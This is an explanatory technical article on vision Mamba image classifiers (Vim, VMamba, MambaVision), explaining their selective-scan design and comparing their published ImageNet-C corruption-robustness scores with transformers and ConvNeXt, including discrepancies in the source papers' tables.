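# Corruption robustness of state-space token mixers in vision Mamba models

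## How do vision Mamba models scan an image?

Vision Mamba models are neural networks that recognise what is in an image. They scan the image by cutting it into small patches, lining these up in a sequence and processing them one after another while keeping a compressed summary of the patches so far. The technique comes from Mamba, a language model that Albert Gu and Tri Dao published in December 2023 as a less computationally demanding alternative to the transformer, the design behind most large language models. Two groups adapted it to images in January 2024, in networks named Vim and VMamba, and two Nvidia researchers published MambaVision in July.

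Researchers mostly train and test such networks on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs in 1,000 categories. The standard score is top-1 accuracy, the share of validation images for which the network's top-ranked category is correct, and mid-sized vision Mamba models reach about 84%. Most of these photographs are clean, but images from cameras in use can also contain noise, motion blur, fog and compression artefacts. Accuracy falls on such images, and how far it falls depends on the network's design. *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification* (Du, Li and Xu, 2024) and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) measured this drop for scanning networks and compared it with the drop for other designs. Whether scanning should help or hurt depends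 on the route information takes from patch to patch.

### Token mixers

A modern image network represents each patch of an image as a vector of numbers called a token. It alternates between operations that transform each token separately and token mixers, which pass information between tokens. Without a token mixer, the network could not combine an ear in one patch with a tail in another.

The vision transformer, ViT, mixes patches with global self-attention. It computes a query, a key and a value for every patch, compares each query with all the keys, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and uses them to take a weighted sum of the values. Any patch can therefore use information from any other in a single step. DeiT keeps ViT's attention but changes the training so that it needs less data, partly by having the network learn from another network's outputs. Swin confines attention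 to small non-overlapping windows and shifts the windows from layer to layer so that information can cross their borders. ConvNeXt replaces attention with learned filters that combine each patch with its surroundings, applying the same filter at every position. Its filters are larger than those of ResNet, the older convolutional network on which it builds.

The usual argument for replacing attention is that its computation grows with the square of the number of patches. *Vision Mamba* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2024), which introduced Vim, gives 4MD² + 2M²D operations for attention over M patches with D features each, and 8MDN for a scan whose hidden state has N numbers per channel. The comparison slightly favors the scan, because only the attention figure includes the projections into and out of the mixer. At the usual image size of 224 × 224 pixels, with 196 patches and 384 features, attention's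 squared term is only about 30 million operations, while its other term is 116 million. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the smallest Vim roughly matched the smallest DeiT in speed and memory at 512 × 512 pixels, and was 2.8 times faster with 86.8% less memory at 1248 × 1248. Malik and colleagues ran their classification tests at 224 × 224, where efficiency is not much of a reason to prefer a scan.

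### The recurrence

A state-space model (SSM) starts as a differential equation. An input signal x(t) drives a hidden state h(t), and the output y(t) is a reading of that state:

h′(t) = A h(t) + B x(t),  y(t) = C h(t)

A controls how the state changes by itself, B how the input enters the state, and C how the state produces the output. Many versions add a term, D x(t), that carries the input to the output without passing through the state.

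Patches are discrete, so the model needs a discrete form. The standard method, the zero-order hold, treats the input as constant over a short interval of length Δ, the step size, and solves the equation exactly over that interval. This gives

Ā = exp(ΔA),  B̄ = (ΔA)⁻¹(exp(ΔA) − I) ΔB

and the recurrence

hₜ = Ā hₜ₋₁ + B̄ xₜ,  yₜ = C hₜ

At each patch, the model scales down the old state by Ā, adds the new patch with weight B̄, and reads out the result with C. The code for these models keeps A diagonal and negative, so each component of the state decays at its own rate and none can grow without bound.

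Δ controls how much of the old state survives and how strongly the new patch enters. With A = −1 and Δ = 0.1, Ā is 0.905 and B̄ is 0.095B, so about 90% of the old state survives and the new patch enters weakly. With Δ = 2, Ā drops to 0.135 and B̄ rises to 0.865B, so the new patch mostly replaces the old state. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2024) point out in *VMamba* that practical implementations replace the formula for B̄ with its first-order approximation, ΔB. This is nearly exact for Δ = 0.1, but for Δ = 2 it gives the new patch more than twice the weight that the exact formula does.

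Suppose that Δ, B and C are the same at every step. Substituting the recurrence into itself, from a state of zero, then gives

yₜ = C B̄ xₜ + C Ā B̄ xₜ₋₁ + C Ā² B̄ xₜ₋₂ + …

The weight on an earlier patch depends only on how many steps back it lies. That is a convolution, with the kernel

K̄ = (C B̄, C Ā B̄, …, C Āᴹ⁻¹ B̄)

for a sequence of M patches. A fixed SSM is thus a one-dimensional convolution with a very long filter, and software can compute it for all positions at once with the fast Fourier transform instead of stepping through the sequence. It also has a convolution's limitation: the filter is the same whatever the image contains.

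### What selection changes

Mamba drops the assumption that the parameters are fixed. In its selective scan, small learned projections compute Δ, B and C afresh from each patch. A itself stays fixed after training, but Ā = exp(ΔA) now varies too, because Δ does. The recurrence becomes

hₜ = Āₜ hₜ₋₁ + B̄ₜ xₜ,  yₜ = Cₜ hₜ

and the weight that an earlier patch s has in the output at patch t is

Cₜ · Āₜ Āₜ₋₁ ⋯ Āₛ₊₁ · B̄ₛ

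This weight now depends on the content of the patches as well as the distance between them. The content of patch s sets how strongly it enters the state, the content of patch t sets how the state is read, and each patch after s, up to and including t, multiplies the weight by a decay factor. With A diagonal, those factors combine to exp(A(Δₛ₊₁ + … + Δₜ)), so one intermediate patch with a large step size can erase most of what came before it. A corrupted patch can therefore do damage both by adding bad information to the state and by erasing information from earlier patches. The network can also give an uninformative patch, such as plain sky, a small Δ, which leaves the state almost unchanged.

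The model no longer has a single kernel, so the Fourier shortcut doesn't work. Mamba and its descendants instead use a parallel algorithm for recurrences, and the amount of computation still grows only linearly with sequence length.

Liu and colleagues show that the selective scan can be written in the same form as attention, with C as the query, B as the key and Δx as the value, if attention is given a mask that removes all later patches and a term for the accumulated decay. The scan has no counterpart to the softmax, which in a transformer makes the weights positive and forces them to sum to one. A transformer also keeps all the patches available for comparison, whereas a scan can pass information from one patch to a later one only through the hidden state.

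### From a grid to a sequence

The patches of an image have no natural order, so the designer has to choose one. A 224 × 224 image cut into patches of 16 × 16 pixels gives a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches. A row scan goes across each row from left to right, starting with the top row, so the patch in row r and column c (counting from zero) has position 14r + c. A column scan goes down each column, starting with the leftmost, so the same patch has position 14c + r.

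Either choice keeps some neighbours together and pulls others apart:

| Neighbour of a patch | Steps away in a row scan | Steps away in a column scan |
|---|---|---|
| To the right | 1 | 14 |
| Directly below | 14 | 1 |
| Below and to the right | 15 | 15 |
| Below and to the left | 13 | 13 |

With A = −1 and a constant Δ of 0.1, the state retains 90% of a patch's contribution after one step and 25% after fourteen. In a row scan, the state at a given patch would therefore retain far more from its left-hand neighbour than from the one above it, though the two are equally close in the image. Real step sizes vary by channel and patch, and a channel with Δ = 0.001 would still retain 98.6% after fourteen steps. Diagonal neighbours stay 13 or 15 steps apart even if the network scans both ways. The last patch of one row and the first of the next are adjacent in the sequence, though they lie at opposite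 edges of the image.

In a single forward scan, the output at the top-left patch depends on that patch alone, and only the output at the bottom-right patch can depend on the whole image. Adding a backward scan along the same path lets each patch's output also depend on the patches that come after it. Vim, VMamba and MambaVision each handle this limitation differently.

### Vim

Vim stays close to the plain vision transformer but replaces attention with a selective scan. It cuts the image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and keeps the resulting 14 × 14 grid at full size through all 24 blocks. The scan itself receives no coordinates, so Zhu and colleagues add to each patch a position embedding, a learned vector that marks the patch's place in the image.

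Each block scans the sequence forwards and backwards. Each direction has its own short convolution along the sequence, its own projections for Δ, B and C, and its own A. The block multiplies both outputs by a gate, a second set of values computed from the same input, and adds the results. Adding the backward scan and its convolution raised a small test model's ImageNet accuracy from 73.2% to 73.9%. The paper's text describes a different two-way arrangement, which alternates direction from block to block, as "7 points lower" in accuracy, but its results table lists 70.9%, which is 2.3 points below the one-way model.

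Vim classifies an image from a class token, an extra element in the sequence that represents no patch and gathers information from the other elements. Zhu and colleagues tried several positions for it. Accuracy was 75.2% with the token at the head of the sequence and 76.1% with it in the middle, compared with 73.9% when they averaged over all patches without a class token. In the middle, the token has 98 patches on either side, so within any one block the forward scan brings it information from the upper half of the image and the backward scan from the lower half. The patches nearest to it in the sequence come from the middle rows, and Zhu and colleagues link the gain partly to the tendency of ImageNet's objects to be in the centre of the picture.

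A variant of Vim appears in comparisons under nearly the same name. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Vim on overlapping patches, taking one every 8 pixels, which lengthens the sequence and raises the Small model's accuracy from 80.3% to 81.4%. The patches form a 27 × 27 grid, so vertical neighbours are 27 steps apart in a row scan.

### VMamba

VMamba adds column scans. Its token mixer, SS2D (2D selective scan), unrolls the grid along four paths: by rows, by columns, and each of these in reverse. It runs a selective scan along every path, returns the four outputs to their grid positions and adds them. Each of a patch's four direct neighbours is then one step away on some path.

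Liu and colleagues write that each path has a separate scan block, but this doesn't specify how much is separate. In *modeling vmamba*, a port of the revised model on the code-sharing site Hugging Face, every path has its own projections for Δ, B and C and its own A and D, so the network can learn to treat a left-to-right pass differently from a right-to-left one. The four paths share the linear layers before and after them, and a 3 × 3 depthwise convolution, a small filter that acts on each channel separately just before the scan. This convolution mixes each patch with its eight neighbours, so the scan is not VMamba's only token mixer.

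VMamba's layout follows Swin rather than ViT. It has four stages, with grids of 56 × 56, 28 × 28, 14 × 14 and 7 × 7 for a standard image, and the number of features grows as the grid shrinks. The first stage therefore scans 3,136 positions, and vertical neighbours are 56 steps apart in its row scan. Most of the blocks are in the third stage (eight of fourteen in the current Tiny model). VMamba has no position embeddings and classifies from the average over the final grid instead of a class token.

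To check whether information crosses the image, Liu and colleagues mapped how strongly each input pixel affects the centre of the output in trained networks. Only Vim, VMamba and the transformers DeiT and HiViT responded to pixels across the whole image, and VMamba's response was more even than Vim's. In their maps for individual patches, the decay concentrates the weights near the patch but does not confine them there.

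### MambaVision

Hatamizadeh and Kautz (2024) argue in *MambaVision* that scanning suits images poorly because pixels have no sequential order and a step-by-step pass is a poor way to gather global context. Adding a backward scan helps but slows the network down. They therefore use scanning sparingly and rely on other token mixers as well.

MambaVision also has four stages. The first two contain only convolutions. In the third and fourth, the first half of the layers use a Mamba mixer and the second half use self-attention. The attention windows are 14 × 14 patches in the third stage and 7 × 7 in the fourth. For a 224 × 224 pixel image, these match the sizes of the patch grids, so each window covers the entire image. The attention layers can therefore pick up information that the earlier scans miss.

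MambaVision's mixer splits the features into two halves. One half goes through a short convolution and a selective scan, the other goes through a convolution alone, and a final linear layer combines them. The original Mamba uses a causal convolution, which covers only the current and earlier positions in the sequence. MambaVision replaces it with an ordinary convolution, which also covers later positions. The scan still runs in only one direction. The paper's pseudo-code calls it once and makes no reversed copy of the sequence, and the text describes "a single forward pass". Malik and colleagues introduce their tests of VMamba and MambaVision by describing visual state-space models in general as scanning along four paths, which is true of VMamba but not of MambaVision.

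Hatamizadeh and Kautz tested these choices on their Tiny model. In their table, the mixer with a causal convolution and no second branch reached 80.5%, the ordinary convolution 80.9%, and the full two-branch design 82.3%. (The text of the paper gives the first figure as 80.9%, but also calls it a loss of 1.8 points, which matches the table.) The placement of attention also mattered: attention in the first half of the layers gave 81.5%, in the last quarter 81.9%, and in the last half 82.3%. Every arrangement included some attention, so the comparison doesn't show how the scans would perform without it. *A2Mamba* (2025), which proposes a later hybrid of the same family, describes MambaVision as combining convolution, SSM and attention in a single network. Any robustness result for MambaVision therefore applies to that combination.

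The three designs, in sizes with roughly equal numbers of parameters, compare as follows:

| | Vim-S | VMamba-T (revised) | MambaVision-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan directions | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Where it scans | every block | every block | first half of stages 3 and 4 |
| Grids it scans | 14 × 14 | 56 × 56 down to 7 × 7 | 14 × 14 and 7 × 7 |
| Self-attention | none | none | second half of stages 3 and 4 |
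| Parameters | 26 million | 30 million | 32 million |
| ImageNet top-1 accuracy | 80.3% | 82.6% | 82.3% |

Hatamizadeh and Kautz list Vim-S at 80.5% instead of 80.3%, as do Liu and colleagues.

### Two networks under the name VMamba

Liu and colleagues rebuilt VMamba a few months after its release, mainly for speed. The new weights, "VMambav2", are dated 26 May 2024 in the code repository (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2024). The revised paper calls the old network Vanilla-VMamba. This is almost certainly the network labelled v0 in robustness studies, though none of them states this explicitly.

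Both versions use SS2D with four paths, but the blocks around it differ. The original block has a gating branch, like Vim's, and no feed-forward layers (the part of a transformer block that transforms each patch separately). The revised block drops the gate and adds feed-forward layers, so it resembles a transformer block with SS2D in place of attention. The Tiny model grew from 22.9 to 30.2 million parameters, and its throughput rose from 426 to 1,686 images per second. Accuracy on clean images rose only slightly, from 82.2% to 82.6% for Tiny, 83.5% to 83.6% for Small and 83.7% to 83.9% for Base.

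The more interesting change for robustness is that the revision keeps one number per channel in the hidden state, while the original keeps 16. The Tiny model also halved the number of channels it scans, so in the third stage the state on each path shrank from 12,288 numbers (768 channels of 16) to 384. At the end of a path, those 384 numbers summarize 196 patches of 384 features each. In the Small and Base models, the state shrank sixteenfold. These changes barely affect clean accuracy, but that doesn't show that both versions handle noise equally well.

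Malik and colleagues use v2 for their main results and add v0 in an appendix. Du and colleagues published in March 2024, before the revision, and don't say which version they used. Their clean accuracies of 82.2% for Tiny and 83.5% for Small are those of the original version. They list two Base models, at 83.2% and 83.7%, and only the second matches a figure in the revised VMamba paper.

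## How is corruption error measured, and why do published figures for one model differ?

The two robustness studies of VMamba also tested Swin-T, the smallest of the standard Swin networks. Du and colleagues report a mean corruption error (mCE, where lower is better) of 45.9 for Swin-T, and Malik and colleagues report 77.86. Its accuracy on clean images is nearly the same in both papers (81.2% and 80.9%), so most of the difference in mCE probably comes from how each group turned error rates into a score.

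### The ImageNet-C images

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a dataset of ImageNet validation photographs damaged by algorithms that imitate common faults. It has 15 main types of corruption in four groups, plus one extra type per group so that researchers can tune their methods without looking at the main test.

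| Group | Main types | Extra type |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | speckle |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | spatter (rain or mud on the lens) |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression | saturation |

Every corruption type comes in five levels, from barely noticeable to severe. The main set has 15 types, so it holds 75 corrupted versions of each of the 50,000 photographs, or 3.75 million images. Researchers may train networks with ordinary augmentation such as cropping and mirroring, but Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test's corruptions.

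### Corruption error and relative corruption error

Let E(s, c) be the percentage of images that a network gets wrong at severity s of corruption type c. Hendrycks and Dietterich add up the errors over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012:

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)

The mCE is the average of the 15 CE values, written as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100 by definition. Dividing by AlexNet's error compensates for some corruption types being harder than others. Fog, for example, hides an object more often than a change of brightness does. Using AlexNet as the baseline is only a convention, which *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021) also follows. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do", even one that gets every image wrong, in which case the mCE is the average error rate.

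A second score measures how much a network loses when the images get worse. It subtracts the error on clean images first:

Relative CE(c) = Σₛ [E(s, c) − E_clean] / Σₛ [E_AlexNet(s, c) − E_AlexNet,clean]

Relative mCE takes the increase in a model's error from clean to corrupted images, divides it by AlexNet's increase, and averages the result over the 15 corruption types. A model can do better than AlexNet on mCE but worse on relative mCE. ResNet-50 gets 23.9% of clean images wrong, compared with AlexNet's 43.5%. Its mCE is 76.7 and its relative mCE is 105.0, where AlexNet scores 100 on both, so corruption increases its error slightly more than AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the progress from AlexNet to ResNet on corrupted images came mostly from better accuracy in general.

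### The robustness gap

The robustness gap is a simpler version of the same idea: the mean error on corrupted images minus the error on clean images, in percentage points. It needs no reference network. Here are two invented networks, with a reference that gets 80% of images wrong on every type:

| | Clean error | Mean corrupted error | mCE | Robustness gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network P | 16% | 40% | 50 | 24 points |
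| Network Q | 24% | 44% | 55 | 20 points |

P has the better mCE, but Q has the smaller gap. P is the better classifier for a camera in bad weather because it makes fewer mistakes. The gap also matters when judging whether a token mixer gives particular protection against corruption, since P's lead over Q is smaller on corrupted images than on clean ones. The gap is a poor score by itself because a network that guesses at random has a gap of about zero.

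*Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers* (2022) uses a third measure, retention, which is accuracy on corrupted images divided by accuracy on clean ones. In that paper, Swin-T classifies 55.4% of corrupted images and 81.3% of clean images correctly, which gives a retention of 68.1% and a robustness gap of 25.9 points.

### Swin-T on three scales

Swin-T has an mCE of 62.0 on the conventional scale, according to both *Towards Robust Vision Transformer* (2021) and *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), which introduced ConvNeXt. The two papers also list identical Swin-T results on three other test sets, so the later figures probably come from the earlier paper, and I would count this as a single measurement.

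Du and colleagues don't name a reference network or give their formula, but their score is probably lower because they report the plain average error without normalising it. *Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers* supports this explanation. Its accuracies imply average errors of 44.6% for Swin-T and 41.9% for DeiT-S, close to Du and colleagues' scores of 45.9 and 41.2. Their scores for Swin-T and Swin-B are also both 0.74 times the conventional ones, which is roughly the expected ratio of a plain error rate to an AlexNet-normalised one. For comparison, a modified ResNet-50 in the 2022 paper has an average error of 47.9% and an mCE of 61.6, a ratio of 0.78.

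Malik and colleagues state in the caption of their full results table that the errors are relative to ResNet-50's, and ResNet-50 scores exactly 100 on every corruption type. Their main text describes the scores as normalised by ResNet-50's "standard accuracy", but dividing by one fixed accuracy would not produce 100 for every type. They also average over all 19 types instead of the main 15.

A rough check is to divide the conventional scores by ResNet-50's 76.7 and compare the results with averages recomputed from Malik and colleagues' table:

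| | Conventional mCE | Divided by 76.7 | Malik and colleagues, 15 types | Malik and colleagues, 19 types (published) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 62.0 | 80.8 | 81.3 | 77.9 |
| Swin-B | 54.4 | 70.9 | 68.0 | 65.0 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 53.2 | 69.4 | 69.9 | 67.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 46.8 | 61.0 | 59.5 | 56.9 |

The agreement can only be approximate because an average of ratios differs from a ratio of averages, but the change of reference explains most of the gap between 62.0 and 77.86.

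Including the four extra corruption types lowers Swin-T's score by 3.4 points. Its average on those four is 65.1, partly because it scores 32.7 on spatter. The effect varies between networks, and the smallest ViT's score falls only from 154.1 to 153.7. Du and colleagues also describe ImageNet-C as having 19 distortions, but don't specify which ones they averaged.

### Why no single factor converts one set into the other

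The ratio between the two papers' scores is 1.70 for Swin-T, 1.54 for Swin-S and 1.62 for Swin-B, so a constant factor alone doesn't explain the difference.

Some variation is unavoidable when one group divides the error on each corruption type by a reference network's error and the other doesn't. If the reference network gets 40% of images wrong on one corruption and 80% on another, a network with errors of 20% and 60% has a plain average of 40% and a normalised score of 62.5. A network with errors of 32% and 48% has the same plain average but a normalised score of 70, because mistakes on the easier corruption count for more. This weighting matters because Swin-T's score in Malik and colleagues' table ranges from 33 on spatter to 144 on JPEG compression.

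The test images differ too. Malik and colleagues used 5,000 validation images, and at that sample size an error rate near 50% has a standard error of about 0.7 points. The sample may also be unusually easy. In their patch-drop tests, which also use 5,000 images, Swin-T reaches 97.2% accuracy in the first row of results, apparently for undamaged images, compared with 80.9% on the full validation set. They don't specify whether the corruption tests used the same images.

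One entry shows that the choice of reference isn't the only thing that changed. The smallest ViT has a contrast score of 426, meaning its error is 4.26 times ResNet-50's. Because an error rate can't exceed 100%, ResNet-50 must have been wrong on at most 23.5% of these images. In Hendrycks and Dietterich's test, ResNet-50's contrast error was 71% of AlexNet's. If AlexNet is no more accurate on low-contrast images than on clean ones, ResNet-50's error in that test was at least 31%. Malik and colleagues must therefore have used easier images, a better-trained ResNet-50, or both, so the close match for Swin-T in the table above is partly luck.

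The corruptions may also differ. The code from Malik and colleagues can generate corrupted images during the test instead of reading the stored ImageNet-C files. The dataset's instructions, reproduced in the code directory Ecosyste.ms, strongly favour the stored files for consistency. Malik and colleagues credit the imagecorruptions software package. *Corruption Benchmarking*, a guide to the object-detection toolkit MMDetection, notes changes to motion blur and snow in that package.

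Pooling the two papers' scores would therefore mix differences between networks with differences between tests. Comparisons within each paper are safer. If Du and colleagues' figures are plain errors, they can also be used to estimate the robustness gap, which is 45.9 − 18.8 = 27.1 points for Swin-T. Malik and colleagues don't report the ResNet-50 error rates needed to undo the division, so the gap can't be estimated from their figures.

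### Errors in Malik and colleagues' tables

Malik and colleagues' main summary table has two column headings swapped, in both the preprint and the published workshop paper, so anyone relying on them would mistake a high error for a high accuracy. The column headed "OOD Average", which should hold average accuracy on four other image sets, contains the mCE, and the column headed "mCE" contains the accuracy. As printed, the headings would give the smallest ViT an impossible average accuracy of 153.7%. The appendix labels both quantities correctly.

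The mCE figures for MambaVision have a separate problem. For the 12 Swin, ViT, ConvNeXt and VMamba networks, the published mCE matches the average of the 19 scores listed above it. For the three MambaVision networks it doesn't:

| | Published mCE | Average of the 19 listed scores |
|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 66.58 | 73.52 |
| MambaVision-S | 50.50 | 67.25 |
| MambaVision-B | 49.61 | 60.44 |

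The published mCE for MambaVision-T is exactly the average over the 15 corruption types other than the four kinds of noise, on which this network does worst. Leaving out noise does not reproduce the published figures for the other two networks, as it would give 59.93 and 54.64. If the individual scores are right, all three networks are less robust than their published mCE suggests, and MambaVision-S is well behind VMamba-S (53.08) instead of slightly ahead of it.

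## Do state-space backbones make fewer errors on corrupted images?

In both studies that compared them, VMamba makes fewer errors on ImageNet-C than Swin, a transformer that confines attention to windows. VMamba does about as well as DeiT, which uses global attention, at a similar parameter count, and it does as well as ConvNeXt or slightly better.

### VMamba against two kinds of attention

Du and colleagues compared VMamba with Swin, DeiT and two ViT networks. Since their corruption scores appear to be plain error percentages, the table also gives estimated robustness gaps:

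| | Clean accuracy (%) | Corruption score | Robustness gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VMamba-T | 82.2 | 40.0 | 22.2 |
| VMamba-S | 83.5 | 35.5 | 19.0 |
| VMamba-B | 83.2 | 35.7 | 18.9 |
| VMamba-B* | 83.7 | 35.0 | 18.7 |
| Swin-T | 81.2 | 45.9 | 27.1 |
| Swin-S | 83.2 | 41.0 | 24.2 |
| Swin-B | 83.5 | 40.2 | 23.7 |
| DeiT-T | 72.2 | 53.6 | 25.8 |
| DeiT-S | 79.8 | 41.2 | 21.0 |
| DeiT-B | 81.8 | 36.7 | 18.5 |
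| ViT-S | 74.7 | 53.4 | 28.1 |
| ViT-B | 76.8 | 47.8 | 24.6 |

On corrupted images, VMamba's error rate is 4.5 to 5.9 points lower than that of the Swin network with the same size label. Better general accuracy explains very little of this difference. VMamba-B is slightly less accurate than Swin-B on clean images, but corruption lowers its accuracy by 18.9 points, compared with 23.7 for Swin-B.

DeiT-B loses 18.5 points of accuracy on corrupted images, slightly less than VMamba-B. Its error rate on those images is one point higher than VMamba-B's only because its clean accuracy is lower. Retention (corrupted accuracy divided by clean accuracy) is also nearly equal for the two models, at 77.4% for DeiT-B and 77.3% for VMamba-B, compared with 71.6% for Swin-B.

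The apparent exception, VMamba-T's 13.6-point lead over DeiT-T, comes from matching models by size label. DeiT-T has only 6 million parameters, while the original VMamba-T has 22.9 million. DeiT-S, with 22 million, is the fair match, and VMamba-T leads it by 1.2 points. DeiT-S again has the slightly smaller gap (21.0 against 22.2).

So VMamba has a clear advantage over Swin's windowed attention but hardly any over DeiT's global attention. One possible reason is that VMamba and DeiT can pass information across the whole image in a single layer, while Swin needs several. Swin's four-stage layout can't fully explain its larger losses, because VMamba has the same layout.

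Training matters at least as much as the token mixer in these figures. DeiT-B and ViT-B are essentially the same network with different training, yet ViT-B's error on corrupted images is 11.1 points higher and its gap is 6.1 points wider. Both differences are larger than any between VMamba and Swin models of the same size. A comparison between one VMamba network and one transformer can therefore favor either, depending on how the transformer was trained.

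### Vim against DeiT

VMamba differs from DeiT in both layout and mixer. Vim is a closer match because it keeps DeiT's 16 × 16 pixel patches and single full-size grid. Alkin, Beck and colleagues (2024) tested Vim on ImageNet-C in *Vision-LSTM*, which introduced another recurrent image network, ViL. On the conventional AlexNet scale, Vim-T has an mCE of 61.8 and Vim-S has an mCE of 51.5.

Du and colleagues' DeiT scores are about 0.76 times Alkin and colleagues', further evidence that Du and colleagues report unnormalised errors. Converting with the same ratio gives roughly 70 for DeiT-T and 54 for DeiT-S on the AlexNet scale. Vim is therefore ahead by about 9 points at the Tiny size and 3 at the Small size.

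Much of Vim-T's lead over DeiT-T comes from its higher clean accuracy, 76.1% versus 72.2%. Converting Vim's scores to plain errors gives robustness gaps of about 23 points for Vim-T and 20 for Vim-S, compared with 25.8 for DeiT-T and 21.0 for DeiT-S. The conversion is accurate only to within about a point, so Vim-S and DeiT-S are close to a tie. Vim also has a short convolution in every block, which DeiT lacks.

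Vim-T's lead on clean images disappears when the smallest DeiT is trained for longer with a newer recipe. Alkin and colleagues retrained that model with DeiT-III for 820 epochs (passes through the training images) instead of 300, and it reached 76.2%, level with Vim-T. They also tested DeiT-III and ViL on ImageNet-C, but the training for both included Gaussian blur and random colour changes. Gaussian blur is one of ImageNet-C's extra corruptions and resembles defocus blur in the main set. The original DeiT, which trained for 300 epochs like Vim, is therefore the fairer comparison.

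### ConvNeXt and MambaVision

Malik and colleagues tested the revised VMamba and added ConvNeXt and MambaVision. They report scores relative to ResNet-50's errors. For MambaVision, the table gives both the published mCE and the average recomputed from the individual corruption scores.

| | Clean accuracy (%), T / S / B | mCE, T / S / B |
|---|---|---|
| VMamba | 82.28 / 83.48 / 83.76 | 65.05 / 53.08 / 53.76 |
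| MambaVision, as published | 82.10 / 83.22 / 83.96 | 66.58 / 50.50 / 49.61 |
| MambaVision, recomputed | 82.10 / 83.22 / 83.96 | 73.52 / 67.25 / 60.44 |
| ConvNeXt | 81.87 / 82.82 / 83.75 | 67.55 / 59.52 / 56.92 |
| Swin | 80.91 / 82.90 / 83.08 | 77.86 / 63.04 / 64.98 |
| ViT | 75.35 / 81.40 / 84.40 | 153.7 / 79.28 / 42.26 |

VMamba's mCE is 16% to 17% lower than Swin's at every size, compared with 11% to 13% lower in Du and colleagues' test. VMamba has the lower error on 17 of the 19 corruption types at the Tiny size, 14 at Small and 18 at Base, so the result doesn't depend on a few unusual types.

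The agreement is useful because the two groups probably tested different versions of VMamba. VMamba still beat Swin by a clear margin after the revision shrank its hidden state, though the smaller state may have reduced robustness somewhat, and the other changes to the block may have offset the loss.

ConvNeXt is a harder comparison, but VMamba-B's mCE is still 3.2 points lower than ConvNeXt-B's at practically the same clean accuracy. The gap is 2.5 points at Tiny and 6.4 at Small, though VMamba is also slightly more accurate on clean images at those sizes.

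Other published figures suggest that VMamba and ConvNeXt are about equally robust. On the AlexNet scale, ConvNeXt-T has an mCE of 53.2 and ConvNeXt-B of 46.8. Du and colleagues didn't test ConvNeXt, but dividing their VMamba scores by 0.74 to 0.77, the range of ratios seen for the transformers, gives about 52 to 54 for VMamba-T and 46 to 48 for VMamba-B. This conversion is too rough to detect a difference of two or three points, but it makes a large difference unlikely.

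Malik and colleagues write that MambaVision-S performs "significantly better" than the other Small networks, but its recomputed mCE is worse than that of ConvNeXt-S, Swin-S and VMamba-S. MambaVision-B also drops from ahead of VMamba-B to behind ConvNeXt-B, despite having the highest clean accuracy of any Base network except ViT-B.

### Results by type of corruption

An average over 19 corruption types can hide that one model does better than another on some types and worse on others. The next table averages Malik and colleagues' scores separately for each of the four main groups of ImageNet-C, leaving out the four extra types. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) breaks down its results by the same groups.

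| T / S / B | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMamba | 52.5 / 36.3 / 48.0 | 81.8 / 70.7 / 71.2 | 61.4 / 50.1 / 45.4 | 70.9 / 58.0 / 57.1 |
| MambaVision | 104.7 / 99.7 / 88.0 | 77.0 / 73.0 / 68.8 | 59.7 / 49.7 / 43.4 | 68.2 / 62.9 / 56.7 |
| ConvNeXt | 50.6 / 49.3 / 52.8 | 80.7 / 71.9 / 67.9 | 75.1 / 62.6 / 59.3 | 68.3 / 58.4 / 56.3 |
| Swin | 70.2 / 56.9 / 53.7 | 89.5 / 70.1 / 78.0 | 66.4 / 58.2 / 54.4 | 96.1 / 74.4 / 82.1 |
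| ViT | 127.2 / 64.7 / 29.5 | 108.3 / 74.8 / 48.9 | 204.2 / 89.3 / 40.9 | 170.0 / 87.1 / 51.0 |

MambaVision does very badly on noise. MambaVision-T makes more errors than ResNet-50 on Gaussian noise (115) and shot noise (106), and even MambaVision-B scores 97 and 91. Excluding noise, MambaVision is about level with VMamba (66.6, 59.9 and 54.6 against 69.0, 57.9 and 56.2).

VMamba scans in every block and handles noise about as well as ConvNeXt, which uses convolution throughout, so neither scanning nor convolution alone explains MambaVision's weakness on noise. The cause could be how MambaVision combines its mixers, or how it was trained. For a camera that works in low light, where noise is common, the difference in noise robustness matters more than the overall ranking.

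Most of VMamba's lead over ConvNeXt comes from two weather corruptions, fog and frost. They contribute 2.9 of the 3.2 points at the Base size and the whole lead at the Tiny size. Other corruptions contribute much only at the Small size, where VMamba-S's low scores on noise corruptions account for another 2.6 of the 6.4 points.

The fog scores look odd because ConvNeXt-T makes 14% more errors than ResNet-50 in fog but 60% fewer on low-contrast images, although fog also lowers contrast. The frost result is easier to believe, but it isn't specific to scanning, since Swin-B, which uses attention, scores 38.6 on frost, between VMamba-B's 30.8 and ConvNeXt-B's 50.8.

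Swin is weak on two types of digital corruption, pixelation and JPEG compression. Swin-T makes 44% more errors than ResNet-50 on compressed images and 9% more on pixelated ones. These two types account for 30% to 38% of VMamba's lead over Swin, depending on model size, so VMamba would still be well ahead without them.

The plain ViT handles pixelation much better than any other design. ViT-S scores 27 and VMamba-S 66. Even ViT-T, which does badly on most corruption types, scores 52. Patch size could be the reason. ViT starts with patches of 16 × 16 pixels, while VMamba and Swin start with 4 × 4, so pixelation may damage their small patches more. Vim also uses 16 × 16 patches, so its scores by corruption type would help separate the effect of patch size from that of the mixer, but Alkin and colleagues concentrate on the mean.

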